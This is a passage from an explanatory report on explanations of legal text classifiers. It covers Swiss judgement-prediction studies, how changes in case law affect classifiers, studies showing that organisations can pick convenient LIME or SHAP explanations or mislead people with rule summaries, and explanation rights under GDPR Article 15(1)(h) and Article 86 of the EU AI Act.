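The ordinary classifier's explanations agreed with the experts barely more than random choices did, and each figure has a standard error of about three points. Part of this small advantage may come from paragraph length, because a paragraph's score is the sum of its squared token scores divided by the square root of its number of tokens. A paragraph four times as long, with equally strong tokens, therefore scores twice as high.

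Agreement with experts measures an explanation's plausibility, not its faithfulness, so low agreement could be due to the classifier as well as the explanations. Training the classifier to ignore irrelevant cues raised agreement by 4 to 6 points with little effect on accuracy, which suggests that the classifier caused part of the mismatch.

### Swiss cases in three languages

In *Towards Explainability and Fairness in Swiss Judgement Prediction*, Santosh, Baumgartner and colleagues (2024) asked legal experts to mark which passages supported or opposed the outcome in 108 cases from the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. For the 74 cases in the test set, the researchers removed one to four sentences at a time. They counted a passage as supporting the prediction if removing it lowered the classifier's confidence, and as opposing the prediction if removing it raised confidence.

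The table gives F1 scores for predicting the outcome and for identifying the passages that experts marked as supporting it. The last column gives the passage score that would result from labeling a random half of the passages as supporting, calculated from the number of passages of each type.

| Language | Measure | Separate classifier for each language | One classifier for all languages | Same, plus translated cases | Random labels |
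|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | Outcome | 69.1 | 68.7 | 70.6 | |
| German | Supporting passages | 15.1 | 27.0 | 22.0 | 16 |
| French | Outcome | 71.8 | 70.8 | 71.6 | |
| French | Supporting passages | 40.2 | 48.5 | 45.7 | 44 |
| Italian | Outcome | 67.8 | 70.6 | 71.2 | |
| Italian | Supporting passages | 11.2 | 18.8 | 19.7 | 4 |

Adding translated cases to the training data improved predictions in all three languages but made explanations worse in German and French. Santosh and colleagues conclude that better predictions don't necessarily come with better explanations.

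The French explanations score by far the highest, but random labels would score about as well because experts marked a much larger share of the French passages as supporting. The Italian scores are the lowest but exceed chance by the largest factor. The scoring rule also uses only the direction of the change in confidence, so a neutral passage counts as neutral only if removing it leaves confidence exactly the same, which almost never happens.

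In a second test, the researchers replaced the name of the lower court that had heard the case, which takes up about seven words of a 350-word text and should not affect the outcome. Replacing it reversed up to 5% of predictions in each direction, although it changed the classifier's confidence by only one to six points on average. A cue this weak would probably rank low in a list of word scores, even though it can change the prediction in a close case.

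### When case law changes

Courts also change the law. Suppose a court decides that a level of prison overcrowding it used to tolerate now violates prisoners' rights. This is concept shift, so the word scores for a classifier trained on older cases would not show that the precedent was out of date.

The wording of new cases may also change. Staff at the European Court of Human Rights draft the statement of facts during the proceedings and finalise it only after the court has decided. According to Santosh, Xu and colleagues, the court can stress national authorities' failures when it finds a violation and their efforts when it does not. A change in the court's policy could therefore alter both the documents and their labels.

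There is little direct evidence of how distribution shift affects explanations of legal text classifiers. In the human rights dataset, the validation and test cases come from different periods. The ordinary classifier's agreement with the expert was 39.0% on the validation cases and 29.7% on the test cases, but random paragraphs scored 38.7% and 28.2%, so the classifier did barely better than chance in both periods. The samples were also small, and other differences between the periods could have contributed to the drop.

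The Swiss classifiers were trained on cases decided between 2000 and 2014, and the test cases date from 2017 to 2020. Without a comparison with test cases from the earlier period, the results can't show the effect of the time gap. Zhao and colleagues made such a comparison in their date-split experiments, but not with court cases.

Malik and colleagues deliberately mixed cases from 1947 to 2020 in their training and test data. They argue that a useful system must work whatever law is in force, since laws may change before anyone deploys it. That goal is sensible, but a random split can't show whether they met it, because the classifier has already seen other cases from the same years as almost every test case. Testing on cases decided after the last training case would match the situation they describe much more closely.

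### Bordt and colleagues on opposing interests

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative from adversarial uses of explanations. A developer debugging a classifier wants the most informative explanation, while a bank that has refused a loan has reason to prefer one that the applicant can't use against it. By this distinction, a law firm explaining its forecasts to its own lawyers is in a cooperative setting, even though the lawsuit is adversarial.

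Bordt and colleagues argue that legal explanations are meant to help people trust, contest or change a decision, and can do so only if they are true. But for a complicated classifier, they argue, there is no single correct answer to how much each feature contributed. Several methods give defensible answers, and the provider can choose the most convenient one without falsifying anything. Slack and colleagues had shown that a provider can build a classifier to make LIME and SHAP give misleading explanations, but Bordt and colleagues argue that ordinary choices already give the provider enough freedom to get a convenient explanation.

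They identify four such choices and illustrate them with tabular data:

- **The explanation method.** For one person in a census dataset, SHAP gave the first feature a large score, while DiCE, a method based on changing the prediction, ranked the ninth feature highest.
- **The settings.** LIME depends on its kernel width and number of samples, and Shapley values depend on how the software handles missing features.
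- **The classifier.** On a diabetes dataset, a linear model and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, yet their SHAP explanations could differ even when the predictions matched.
- **The reference data.** In a constructed example, comparing a person with one group instead of the whole population moved almost the entire SHAP score from one feature to another.

They did not test text, but the same freedom exists there. In the "not bad" example, an organisation could reverse the ranking just by choosing whether to delete words or replace them with a neutral filler.

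### Whether rules could restrict the choice

A regulator could take these choices away by prescribing one method, a fixed way to remove words, an output scale and a number of artificial texts. This would counter much of what Bordt and colleagues describe, even if the prescribed method were no more "correct" than the alternatives, because the organisation could no longer choose a method after seeing the results.

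The rule would also have to cover the random seed. Suppose an embarrassing word appears among the top five in 80% of LIME runs. An organisation that is allowed to run LIME five times and send the best result has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of getting at least one list without that word. A regulator could prevent this by choosing the seed after the organisation has submitted the classifier, or by requiring the average of many runs.

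The choice of classifier is harder to control. An organisation could train ten equally accurate classifiers and deploy the one with the most acceptable explanations. This selection does some good if that classifier relies less on a problematic word. If it differs from the others only in how it responds to fragments that no applicant would submit, its explanations improve without any improvement in its decisions. Bordt and colleagues doubt that an examiner could show that an accurate network was an inappropriate choice, even with access to the code and training data.

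Disclosing the settings helps only someone who can rerun the explanation, which requires access to the classifier. Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner with that access no longer needs the organisation's explanations, because the examiner can submit test cases and check directly for discrimination.

This is convincing for checking a known concern. An examiner who suspects that a classifier favours certain names can swap the names in a thousand applications, much as the Swiss researchers swapped the names of courts. But documents contain thousands of different words, and the examiner first has to suspect the right one. Few examiners would think of testing "represented". Word scores could suggest what to test, if the examiner computes them and then confirms the result by changing the text. Bordt and colleagues accept that an examiner's tests may resemble explanation methods, as long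 as the examiner, not the organisation, designs and runs them.

Independent access to the classifier therefore makes LIME and SHAP more useful to auditors, but it is much less help to a rejected applicant who receives one list of words and can't query the classifier.

### Misleading explanations and trust

An explanation can mislead people even when it predicts a classifier's output almost perfectly. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) studied this with tabular records of about 32,000 US defendants released on bail. Its explanations were short sets of if-then rules that approximate the whole classifier, generated with a modified version of the MUSE method rather than with LIME or SHAP.

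Lakkaraju and Bastani first asked 47 law students which features a bail classifier should and should not use. The students most often rejected race and gender, and most often wanted previous jail terms and previous failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a classifier that used race and gender but neither of the features the students most wanted. They showed 41 of the students either the classifier or one of three explanations of it, and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

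| What the students saw | Agreement with the classifier | Students who trusted it |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender and the desired features | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with neither | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with only the desired features | 98.2% | 88% |

Leaving out race and gender barely reduced accuracy because other features are correlated with them. With only about ten students in each group, the difference between 70% and 88% could easily be due to chance, but the difference between 9% and 88% could not. A warning that the explanations showed only correlations did not prevent the effect. When six other students could explore different explanations interactively, only one trusted the classifier.

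Lakkaraju and Bastani's result does not transfer directly to LIME or SHAP, because their algorithm could leave features out, whereas LIME and SHAP normally score every word. The nearest equivalent for text would be to filter the list of scored words before anyone sees it. An organisation that removed names and places as "uninformative" could hide the words that reveal a person's ethnicity, and the remaining list might look as reasonable as the bail rules did.

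### GDPR Article 15(1)(h)

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to information about automated decisions. Under Article 15(1)(h), an organisation must give the person "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the significance and expected consequences of the processing for them. The duty covers at least the decisions described in Article 22, which are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects.

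A decision can still meet this definition even if a human signs off on it. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that in the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's highest court treated a credit score itself as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning could cover a classifier that scores written job applications for an employer. It would probably not cover a judge who reads a predicted outcome but decides the case independently.

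When Bordt and colleagues wrote their paper, lawyers still disagreed about whether the GDPR created a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of this dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet told her little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight.

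The judges held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a genuine right to an explanation of how the automated process works and of its result. The organisation must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their personal data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The judges added that a national court could accept an explanation of how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different.

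Neither the GDPR nor the ruling mentions LIME or SHAP. A word list from either method could help show which parts of a person's text influenced the result. It is unlikely to be enough on its own, because it doesn't include what the classifier was predicting, what other data the organisation used, or how the organisation turned the output into a decision.

The words "actually applied" also make faithfulness a legal matter. According to the Austrian court, the information that Dun & Bradstreet gave the customer suggested that her credit was good, although the assessment had led to her rejection. A word list that does not reflect the classifier's behaviour would have a similar defect. An organisation that has never compared its explanations with a random baseline has little basis for claiming they describe what it actually did.

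Word scores also do not directly show how changing the text would change the result. In the original "not bad" example, "bad" has a Shapley value of 0, but deleting it would change the decision from acceptance to rejection if an organisation accepts only texts that score at least 0.5. LIME's score of 0.4 matches the effect of deleting the word here, but it may not in a longer text. Running the classifier on the changed text and reporting the new result would be simpler and more reliable.

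Trade secrets do not automatically override this right. An organisation that claims a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides. The authority can also demand any information it needs for its work. This could provide some of the independent access needed to check LIME or SHAP, although the ruling does not require such a check.

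### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU AI Act creates a right to an explanation of some decisions that humans make with the help of AI. It applies to most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which, as DLA Piper notes, include many used in employment, essential services and the administration of justice. A person can request an explanation if an organisation bases a decision on such a system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must clearly explain the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law, such as the GDPR, does not already provide it.

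Article 86 of the AI Act has formally applied since 2 August 2026. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, a law firm's summary of the 2026 amendment, confirms that this general application date still stands. The amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, postpones the main rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, but those rules are in Chapter III, so the delay does not cover Article 86, which is in Chapter IX.

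Few people may be able to use Article 86 yet. The rules that classify a system as high-risk have been postponed to December 2027. The amended Article 111 also exempts high-risk systems already in use before that date unless their design later changes significantly. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities, which would include courts, have until 2 August 2030 to comply. On a plain reading, a person could therefore have difficulty enforcing Article 86 until December 2027, or perhaps until 2030 if a court uses an older system. No ruling has yet tested this interpretation.

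Article 86 does not mention LIME or SHAP either. A faithful list of influential words might help explain one of the main elements of a decision, such as which passages in an application lowered its score. It cannot explain the system's role in the decision, because that depends on what people did with the output. An employer would have to disclose, for example, whether a recruiter read the application or rejected everyone below a certain score.
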